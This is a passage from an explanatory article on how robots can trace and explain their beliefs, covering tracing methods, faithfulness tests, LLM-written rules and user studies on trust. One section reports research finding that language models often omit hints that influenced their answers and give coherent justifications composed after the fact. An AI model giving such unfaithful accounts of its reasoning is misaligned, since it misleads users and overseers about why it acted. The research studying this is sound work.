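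The language model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, then rewrites the text. Its instructions are to shorten the text, use easier language and keep the meaning. In the published example it does this well. It describes Plan X as "cheaper, faster, shorter, and better" and gets all six numbers right. It also adds "time units" after the durations, which had no unit in the original. This addition is harmless, but it shows that the model can add to the text as well as shorten it. No later step checks whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

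### How the rewritten explanations scored

The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person, which gave $18 \times 17 / 2 = 153$ pairs to compare. They measured the length of each explanation in words and its readability with the Flesch reading ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{words}{sentences} - 84.6 \times \frac{syllables}{words}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. To find out whether the model had preserved the meaning, they measured the similarity between the original and the rewritten text on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were:

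| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18.7 | 87 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 741.7 | 104.7 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,788.6 | 131.8 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

At 150 words a minute, a robot would need almost 12 minutes to read out an average original text at the highest level of detail, but less than one minute to read out the new version. Readability also improved at the two higher levels. At the lowest level, the original was already short and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

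When the researchers asked the model for even shorter explanations, the average length at the highest level fell from 120.7 to 61 words, and the similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Generating an explanation took about 10 to 20 seconds, which is slow for a conversation.

The model turned one explanation of 4,876 words into 941 words of bullet points with a readability score of −147, when the next-lowest score was 56. The formula gives a score far below zero only when sentences are extremely long, so the software probably counted whole lists as single sentences.

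The evidence that the meaning survived is much weaker. The similarity measure counts how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring very common words, and compares the two lists of counts $a$ and $b$:

$$similarity = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

This measure ignores word order. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" have a similarity of 1, although they contradict each other.

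It can also prefer a false explanation to a true one. Take the sentence "The blue cube was on the purple cube." Without the common words, its counts are one "blue", one "purple" and two "cube". Here are two ways that a model might rewrite it:

| Rewritten sentence | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The blue cube was on the purple cube, and the purple cube is fragile. | No, adds a reason | 0.95 |
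| The blue block was on it. | Yes | 0.29 |

A similarity above 0.7 therefore shows that the two texts share much of their vocabulary, but not that the rewritten text is sound. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues describe their explanations as semantically faithful, but establishing that would require comparing each claim in the new text with the retrieved facts. At the highest level of detail, the model removes about 93% of the words. Much of this is repetition, but the similarity score doesn't show which facts were removed with it.

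A program could easily do part of this comparison by checking that every number in the explanation also appears in the retrieved text, next to the name of the right run. Detecting an added reason would be harder, because the program would first have to translate the prose back into literals, and no solver can check that translation either.

Eiter and colleagues mention preliminary work in which a language model parses the user's question and later translates the set of conflicting rules found by a debugging method into ordinary language. The reasoning between these two steps can still be checked. But the same misunderstanding could affect both steps, so that a person asks about one cube, the solver reasons about another, and the final text appears to answer the original question.

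### Writing the rules

A language model can also write the knowledge base. The solver and the tracing program then work exactly as before, and a trace can still be both sound and faithful, but it can't show that the model's rules are true.

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for rules about stability, and one of its suggestions is

$$\neg stable(A) \leftarrow on(A, B),\ ball(A)$$

Under this rule, a ball on top of another object is unstable. The robot's tasks include putting a yellow ball on an orange cube and a tennis ball on a blue one, and the balls stay where it puts them, but the rule sounds plausible because balls roll. If a person asks why the robot believes the yellow ball is unstable, it will answer, "Because it is a ball and it is on the orange cube."

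The robot might discover the mistake by seeing a ball stay on a cube. But if its planner avoids stacks that the robot believes are unstable, the rule can keep it from ever putting a ball on a cube and seeing that it stays. A rule that the robot learned from its own examples would have at least some observations behind it, while one suggested by a language model may have none from this table.

*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, July 2026) reports how well models can write a complete set of rules. The researchers gave each model an empty file, 100 training examples and up to an hour, during which it could run the solver and edit its rules. The rules had to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes (CLEVR), real photographs (GQA) and short videos of colliding objects (CLEVRER). They then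 tested the rules on 200 new questions and repeated each experiment three times.

| Author of the rules | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER | Rules for GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 343 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 274 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| People | 100% | 77.5% | none available | 57 |

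The best models wrote more accurate rules for GQA than people had. However, gpt-oss-120b's sessions ended after one or two actions, before it had written anything. GPT-5's rules for GQA often produced no answer, and it did better, at 50.2%, when it wrote them in a single attempt without running the solver. Showing GPT-5 rules that people had written for a different collection lowered its accuracy by 3 to 19 percentage points. The researchers could not confirm why.

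When a robot explains itself, it matters whether bad rules produce a wrong answer or no answer. With no answer, the robot can say that it doesn't know, but it can support a wrong answer with a sound trace. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, most of the few remaining errors were wrong answers, which occurred on 2.3% to 3.4% of the questions. With GPT-5, 14.0% of questions got a wrong answer and 13.5% got no answer.

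These experiments skip the difficult step of translating images and language into a formal representation. The data sets supply the contents of each scene and a formal version of each question, so the models had to write only the rules that connect them. The scoring also covers only the answers, not the reasons behind them. On CLEVR, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score with an average of 70 rules, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 132. Traces through the two sets of rules could look quite different, and a perfect score on 200 questions doesn't show that either set gives sensible reasons. A rule with a superfluous condition, like the tabletop robot's condition about the apple, could pass this test.

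Designers could label every rule with its source. The explanation of the unstable ball would then end, "according to a rule that a language model suggested and I have not tested." Designers could also keep the language model's rules separate from the rest until the robot has tried them in simulation.

### When the model makes the choice

In some systems, a language model predicts the next task and a logic solver plans how to do it. *Combining LLM, Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning, and Human-in-the-loop Feedback*, by Fu, Jauw and Sridharan, describes such a system for a simulated household assistant. While the assistant works on one task, GPT-4o predicts the next, such as reading the newspaper after making coffee. The assistant then uses its knowledge base to adapt the prediction to the house. If the prediction is to serve hot chocolate in a mug and there is no mug, the assistant can substitute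 a cup. An answer set program plans the actions for both tasks together, and the person can reject the prediction before the assistant acts on it.

Suppose this assistant fetches a newspaper and the person asks why. A trace through the plan can reach the goal of getting the newspaper ready, but the language model supplied that goal, and no rule in the knowledge base implies it. An honest answer would be, "Because I predicted that you would want to read it." If the person then asked why the assistant predicted that, the question would be about the language model.

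If we ask a language model why it chose an action, its reply may be a reason that it composed after the choice. Imagine a version of the tabletop robot in which a language model chooses every action. At step 3, the robot picks up the yellow ball. A person asks why it didn't pick up the purple cube, and the model replies that the blue cube was on top of the purple one. That is true and would have been a good reason, but the model may have chosen the ball because it came first in the list of objects in its prompt. To test this, we could put the purple cube first in the list, leave the scene unchanged and see whether the robot now reaches for the purple cube.

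Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

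In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used no hints. They asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The arguments can't both explain the answers, and the researchers found preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards "yes" or "no" before they reasoned. By the researchers' measure, the rate of these contradictory answers was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

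The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the experiments detect different things. Reversed questions catch a bias only if it makes the model contradict itself, while the hints show what happens when something is known to have influenced an answer. The hints are probably the better guide for a robot, since its prompt is full of details that could sway a choice, such as the order of the objects or an example from an earlier day. Both experiments used text questions and models that have since been replaced, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a current robot. Engineers can still use the method on one, because a robot's prompt is as easy to edit as any other.

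A robot's prompts can also contain reasons written after the choices they explain. *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Dodampegama and Sridharan, describes a household agent that uses a language model to predict the next task of partners it hasn't worked with before. The prompt includes two routines from earlier days, with a reason for each task supplied by either a designer or the language model. These reasons may improve the predictions, but they are interpretations of what people did and may differ from the people's own reasons.

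### A knowledge base beside the model or in control of it

If a language model chooses every action a robot takes, a designer could still add a knowledge base and use it to explain those actions. How useful the resulting traces are depends on whether the knowledge base affects what the robot does.

Suppose the tracing program only explains the language model's choices. The model chooses the yellow ball, and the program finds a rule under which the robot couldn't have picked up the purple cube. The explanation is sound, but the rule didn't influence the choice. It belongs to a separate system that happens to agree with the model, like the rules that the tabletop robot learns alongside its image classifier.

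Now suppose the robot checks every action the model proposes and carries out only those that the rules allow. If the model proposes picking up the purple cube at step 3, the solver finds the rule against picking up covered objects and rejects the proposal. The trace of that rejection is faithful because the rule stopped the robot.

Recording the rejected proposals would also solve a problem with the tabletop robot's answers to "why not?" questions. Its traces can show an obstacle to an action that the robot never had any reason to take. With this record, the robot could distinguish "I was going to pick up the purple cube, but the blue cube was on it" from "I never considered it, and the blue cube was on it anyway."

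The rules explain less of the robot's choice when they leave the model more actions to choose from. If they rule out 19 of 20 actions, a trace of those 19 rejections explains almost everything. If they rule out only five, the trace explains why the chosen action was allowed, but not why the model selected it over the other 14 allowed actions.

Fu and colleagues let the language model influence the choice of the next task more than individual actions, which the solver plans. They compared their system with simpler versions in a simulated home with 36 objects, four rooms and 11 types of action. Five people each arranged tasks into 20 sequences of ten, making 1,000 tasks in total. Having the solver rather than the language model plan the actions raised the proportion of tasks completed but improved the predictions only slightly. Using domain knowledge to correct the model's predictions helped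 much more. The full system, which also put relevant context in the prompt and asked people for help, did best. The assistant always knew the true state of the home, so these results don't include the errors that cameras would add.

*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) divides the work in the same way. GPT-4o mini anticipates tasks, and Answer Set Prolog does the logical reasoning. The teams consist of a human and up to three agents that work this way.

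Deleting a rule and running the robot again also shows whether the rule constrains the model or is used only for explanations. If the rule against picking up covered objects is used only for explanations, deleting it changes what the robot says about the purple cube but not its behaviour. If the rule constrains the model, the robot may try to pull the purple cube out from under the blue one after the rule is deleted.

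## How the explanations have been tested

Mota and colleagues tested the tabletop robot's explanations on 40 real scenes, each with five to seven objects, and 40 simulated scenes, each with seven to nine. The robot planned for five randomly chosen goals in each scene and answered four questions about every plan, for a total of 200 plans and 800 questions in each set of scenes.

The researchers first asked the robot to describe its plan, then to justify an action chosen at random from that plan. Next, they changed one detail of the action at random, for example from "put the blue cube on the table" to "put the blue cube on the tennis ball", and asked why the robot hadn't done that. Finally, they asked about a belief related to the previous two questions.

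### Precision and recall of the answers

The researchers compared the literals in each answer with those in an expected answer. If $A$ is the set of literals in the robot's answer and $E$ is the expected set, then

$$precision = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad recall = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Suppose the expected explanation for why ob1 is unstable is that ob2 is below it, ob2 is small and ob1 is big. If the robot gives the first two reasons, omits the third and adds that it isn't holding the apple, its precision and recall are both 2/3.

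The robot answered the questions both without and with the rules it had learned. Each cell of the table gives the figure without these rules first, then the figure with them.

| Question | Precision, real scenes | Recall, real scenes | Precision, simulated | Recall, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | 78.54% → 100% | 67.52% → 100% | 70.78% → 100% | 57.98% → 100% |
| Why this action? | 76.29% → 95.25% | 66.75% → 95.25% | 65.63% → 93.0% | 57.75% → 93.0% |
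| Why not that action? | 96.61% → 96.55% | 64.04% → 100% | 90.53% → 96.38% | 65.15% → 100% |
| Why this belief? | 96.67% → 99.02% | 95.6% → 100% | 92.73% → 98.44% | 90.27% → 99.21% |

The learned rules greatly improved recall for actions not taken, because the robot can cite an obstacle only if it has the rule that makes it an obstacle. They made much less difference to answers about beliefs, and Mota and colleagues explain that many questions don't depend on the learned rules. In real scenes, the rise in precision for beliefs was equivalent to about five of the 200 answers changing from entirely wrong to entirely right. The researchers report no significance tests, so part of this small rise could be chance. Precision and recall were much lower when they removed rules related to the robot's goal, but they give no figures.

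Mota and Sridharan had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2020, with 20 scenes and 400 questions in each setting, and got similar results. With the learned rules, precision and recall for beliefs in real scenes both rose from 95.74% to 100%. For actions not taken, recall rose from 68.89% to 100% but precision fell from 100% to 95.92%. The robot found every expected obstacle but also gave some reasons that weren't in the expected answers.

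Both papers attribute the remaining errors to extra literals, but these can't explain all the errors in justifying actions. Extra literals don't reduce recall, and recall was only 95.25% in real scenes and 93% in simulated ones. Precision was the same as recall, so the robot probably sometimes gave a wrong reason in place of the right one.

### What the scores measure

Plan descriptions probably scored lower because many of the plans were wrong, since the program only has to read the actions from the answer set. Without the learned rules, 49% of the plans for real scenes failed to achieve the goal, and none failed with them. If the expected answers described correct plans, the robot would have lost marks for accurately describing wrong ones.

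An unfaithful answer could still score 100% on both precision and recall. This would happen if a trace cited a rule that the robot had learned only after its neural network judged a stack unstable, and the expected answer contained the same literals.

A sound answer could also score badly. Two rules support the belief that the large ball on the rubber duck is unstable. The expected answer might be that the ball is above the duck and the duck has an irregular surface, while the robot gives the ball's position and the sizes of the two objects. Only one of the robot's three reasons matches the two expected ones, so its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2.

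The scores also depend on the expected answers, which the researchers drew up partly by hand and partly with software that selected relevant literals. Neither paper describes this software. If it used the same rules as the tracing program, some of the agreement was guaranteed. The expected answers seem to have been based on the robot's own observations rather than the true scene, since its precision for beliefs in real scenes was 99.02% even though it gets about 15% of spatial relations wrong.

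The experiment therefore tested whether the program could retrieve the expected literals from the robot's knowledge, not whether those literals had produced its beliefs. Mota and colleagues have a separate hypothesis that tracing finds the right supporting rules and beliefs, and they support it mainly with example dialogues. The dialogues show that the method can work but not how often it does. The scores for belief questions are some indirect evidence, but they cover only the literals in the answers, not the rules connecting them.

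### Deleting a rule and solving again

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something and checking whether the result changes as the explanation implies. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes tests of this kind for language software. Erasing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most relevant should change the output, while erasing the least relevant parts should not.

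*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test must also be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on explanation methods that produce the same output even when researchers randomise the model's weights, so their explanations can't depend on anything the model has learned.

According to the trace for the purple cube, the robot didn't pick up that cube at step 3 because it had put the blue cube on top of it at step 2. The first test of this explanation is to delete the rule against picking up covered objects and run the solver again.

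The robot will probably still believe that it doesn't pick up the purple cube, because Mota and colleagues' program assumes that the robot doesn't perform an action unless the program implies that it does (a closed-world assumption). A researcher who looked only at this belief might wrongly conclude that deleting the rule had no effect.

Testing whether the action has become possible is more informative. The researchers could keep the record up to step 2, require the robot to pick up the purple cube at step 3, and look for an answer set. There is none with the rule, but there should be one without it, because the robot's hand is empty and nothing else forbids the pick-up.

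This would confirm that the rule was an obstacle. To find out whether it also influenced the robot's plan, the researchers could remove the rule and have the robot plan again from the start. The new plan would probably be the same, since the robot had no need to pick up the purple cube.

### When a second support hides the first

Deletion can also mislead when a belief has two supports. The trace explains the belief that the blue cube is on the purple one by the causal law for putting things down. But the cameras also photograph the scene after the robot acts, and the robot sometimes gives an observation as its reason for a belief, as it did for the tennis ball. If both the law and an observation support the belief about the blue cube, deletion gives these results:

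| Causal law | Observation | Does the robot still believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | yes |
| deleted | kept | yes |
| kept | deleted | yes |
| deleted | deleted | no |

Deleting one support at a time would suggest that neither matters. (If the program used later observations only as reality checks, deleting the law could produce a contradiction and leave no answer set.)

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses this problem, called overdetermination, in neural networks. In its example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, so a simple test implies that her throw wasn't a cause. Redundancy is common in neural networks, so researchers may have to remove sets of components together. For a belief with $n$ supports, there are $2^n - 1$ sets to try, or seven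 for three supports.

Systems that reason with explicit arguments have the same problem. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) shows that if an explanation must cite something the conclusion wouldn't have held without, there may be no explanation when the reasons are redundant. The paper instead uses a definition of causation that allows a combination to be the cause. In the blue cube example, the combination would be the causal law and the observation.

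The tabletop robot's neural network can also hide the effect of a deletion. Suppose researchers delete both rules that imply the large ball on the duck is unstable. The remaining rules give no answer, so the robot passes the image to the network, which may also label the stack unstable. The robot would then hold the same belief even if the network had played no part in the original judgement. To avoid this, the researchers would have to disable the network during the test.

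Another possible test is to keep only the rules and facts in the trace and check that these are enough to produce the belief. But any sound trace without circular reasoning or "not" conditions will pass, even if it has nothing to do with how the robot formed the belief.

### Changing a literal or the scene

Another test is to reverse a literal that the trace lists as a reason, such as the one stating that the purple cube is below the blue one. The researchers have to make the change where the trace ends. For example, they could edit the record so that the robot put the blue cube on the table at step 2, and edit any later observations to match. If the trace is right, the solver should then allow the robot to pick up the purple cube. Adding a statement that the purple cube isn't below the blue one would make the program inconsistent, because the rules would still imply that it is.

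They should also change something that isn't in the trace, such as the size of the toy pig, and check that this makes no difference. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) uses the same two checks for explanations of emotions, which should be sensitive to relevant changes and unaffected by irrelevant ones.

These edits test only the knowledge base. To test the cameras and image software too, the researchers have to change the physical scene. After step 2, a person could move the blue cube off the purple cube and onto the table, then have the robot take a new image. If the robot will now pick up the purple cube, its belief depends on the current image as well as its record of the earlier action. If it still won't, it may give the record more weight than the image, or its image software may have missed the change. The researchers could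 tell which by checking what the robot recorded from the new image.

The test would also need a control, such as lifting the blue cube and putting it back, in case the disturbance itself affects the robot. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests AI models that reason about images. Software removes an object from an image, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning changes. As a similar control, they also test images that the software has reconstructed without removing anything. In a manual check of 141 examples, 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions were correct. Moving real cubes avoids editing errors but takes longer.

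### Comparing the trace with a log

Deleting rules and changing scenes show what a belief depends on at the time of the test. To find out how the robot originally formed the belief, researchers need a log from when it did so. That log might contain the same belief about the blue cube three times. The robot's plan included the cube's position at step 3 before the robot moved anything, the record of the action at step 2 then supported the belief, and a camera image might have confirmed it.

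A trace that ends at the action matches only the second of these entries. It would be a good answer to "why did you believe this after you put the cube down?" but not to the same question about when the robot was planning.

The log must come from the solver and the perception software, because a log written by the tracing program would only show that the program was consistent with itself. The researchers would also have to decide in advance whether a trace counts as a match if it includes only one of two recorded supports. They could then report the percentage of the 200 belief traces that matched the log, which would fit the argument in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that it's unproductive to classify explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Neither robot paper reports such a comparison.

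### When people want explanations, and what they want to hear

The robot experiments also had no participants to judge the answers, and the researchers chose many of the questions at random. In real life, people are more likely to ask about something that surprises them.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) reports a study with 33 volunteers from academic institutions. Each participant read at least three of six stories about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In an example from the paper, a person asks the robot to load cups from a table into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table but goes to the dishwasher first because its door is closed.

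Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise a 50% probability to about 77%. The analysis covered 120 responses, but each participant gave several, so it had less independent evidence than 120 responses from different people would provide.

The participants also rated the usefulness of six types of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5:

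| What the explanation contains | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action | 1.53 |

These results suggest that a robot should give the few beliefs that made the difference. For the purple cube, it could say that the blue cube was on top and leave out the lines linking "on", "above" and "below". But the participants judged written explanations of actions, not belief traces, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the robot better afterwards.

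*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes a study closer to belief tracing, in which people compared logical proofs of the same conclusion. In one task, 60% found a proof that eliminated intermediate terms easier to understand than a more detailed proof, 10% preferred the detailed one, and 30% saw no difference. In another task, 70% found the inference steps in a proof from the reasoning program Elk easier than those in an elimination proof. Participants disagreed on whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short one with difficult steps. These comparisons don't show whether participants could use a proof to predict a system's beliefs.

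### Why this rather than that?

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, as Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) point out in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is called the foil.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, generates such explanations by filtering the full explanation of what a software agent did. His method uses a tree of the agent's goals and plans. To explain action $X$ instead of $F$, it keeps a goal $N$ only if $N$ is above $X$ in the tree but not above $F$:

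$$above(N, X) \wedge \neg above(N, F)$$

It filters beliefs and preferences similarly, but also keeps those that mattered at the point where the paths to $X$ and $F$ separate. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, isn't in her office, where the agent could have got better coffee. If a person asks why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing one, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers using its own.

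If the person doesn't name a foil (the alternative to compare against), the method combines the explanations for all possible foils. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The contrastive explanations got only slightly longer as the full ones grew beyond about ten parts.

A tracing program could use a similar filter. Suppose a person asks why the tabletop robot picked up the yellow ball at step 3 instead of the purple cube. Both actions required an empty hand, so the robot could leave out that condition and say only that the blue cube was on the purple one.

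Winikoff recruited participants online to find out what people thought of contrastive explanations. Each read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

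People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail didn't differ significantly between the groups that received explanations.

In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the pancake robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was flipping it by throwing it. The filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have been thinking of throwing, in which case the explanation addressed the wrong alternative.

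### Trust and correct understanding

Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust was 3.5 instead of 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 instead of 3.17 for the drone. But the group without explanations had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, also higher than those for full explanations, though not significantly. (Elsewhere in the paper, the two medians for full explanations are swapped, but the group without explanations has the higher median either way.) In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received a full one. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust.

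The evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants rated their understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). If there were no real effect and the six tests were independent, the probability of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 26%. Participants also only rated their understanding and didn't have to predict what either system would do in a new situation.

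Winikoff describes an earlier study by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. In that study, contrastive explanations made no significant difference to people's understanding, but they did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

Other research also gives mixed results. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites one study that found robot explanations can fail to improve understanding or decisions, and another in which several levels of explanation improved comprehension. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) describes a robotics study in which explanations made people more effective only when the robot's ability was low. This may be because a very capable robot makes few mistakes for people to catch.

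Trust depends on people's existing attitudes as well as on the explanation. In Winikoff's study, people who trusted technology in general tended to trust the pancake robot and the drone more, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.38 respectively. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) cites evidence that explanations repair trust better among people who already have a positive attitude towards robots.

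Ratings of trust can be less reliable than they look. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared several designs for explanations by a language model and found that people rated the robot as more dependable with one design than with another (p = 0.047). After a correction for multiple comparisons, that difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.134), but people still rated the design's explanations as significantly more complete.

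Without feedback, people may not notice that their trust is misplaced. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 128 students received advice from an AI assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. Because they didn't learn whether the advice was right, their reliance on it didn't change systematically with experience. The experiment wasn't about robots, but a person who hears a robot's fluent trace may also get no feedback.

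None of these studies tested whether traces help people understand a robot's beliefs. Researchers could test this by showing participants the trace for the purple cube, then a picture of the blue cube on the table, and asking whether the robot could now pick up the purple cube. They could compare these predictions with what the robot does and with the predictions of people who saw no trace. They should also include traces that start from a false observation. If a trace shows that the robot is wrong about where a cube is, a person who understands the trace should trust that belief less.

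### Correcting the robot's picture of the scene

An explanation that exposes a robot's false belief is most useful if the person can then correct it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that lets people do this with a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a person asks why the robot can't do something, a language model looks for a difference between what the person seems to believe and what the robot's software contains. The software might not include the type of object involved or the skill needed, the robot might not have detected the object in the scene, or it might believe that a necessary condition isn't met.

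The robot may explain that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open. If the person replies that it's closed, the system changes the robot's record. If the robot can't find an object, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 prepared episodes, running each three times:

| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
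|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the robot's record | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition for an action isn't met | 11 | 78.79% |
| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.12% |

Many of the errors about unmet conditions came from unclear names in the robot's software. The software called a kitchen cabinet "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes misread this as an Ikea bag. Accuracy on this task rose to 92.42% when the researchers added a dictionary of unusual names. A model that received the image and the question, but no information from the robot's software, did considerably worse on all three tasks.

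One author and a language model judged the answers, and the reported accuracy is the average of their judgements. The two agreed closely, but the same model had also produced the answers. A human judge from outside the team would have been a more independent check.

The explanations of unmet conditions resemble the first step of a belief trace. They identify the condition that prevents an action, but not why the robot believes the condition is unmet. Tracing that belief could help a person decide what to correct. For instance, if the blue cube has slid off the purple one, a trace could show that the robot still believes the blue cube is there because of the action at step 2. The person would then know that the robot hadn't noticed the cube slip, and could tell it to look again.

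Besch and colleagues demonstrated the system on the real robot themselves. In a future user study, they plan to measure whether people find the explanations helpful and trust the robot more. The study could also measure whether people identify the false belief and correct the right record without changing the robot's true beliefs.
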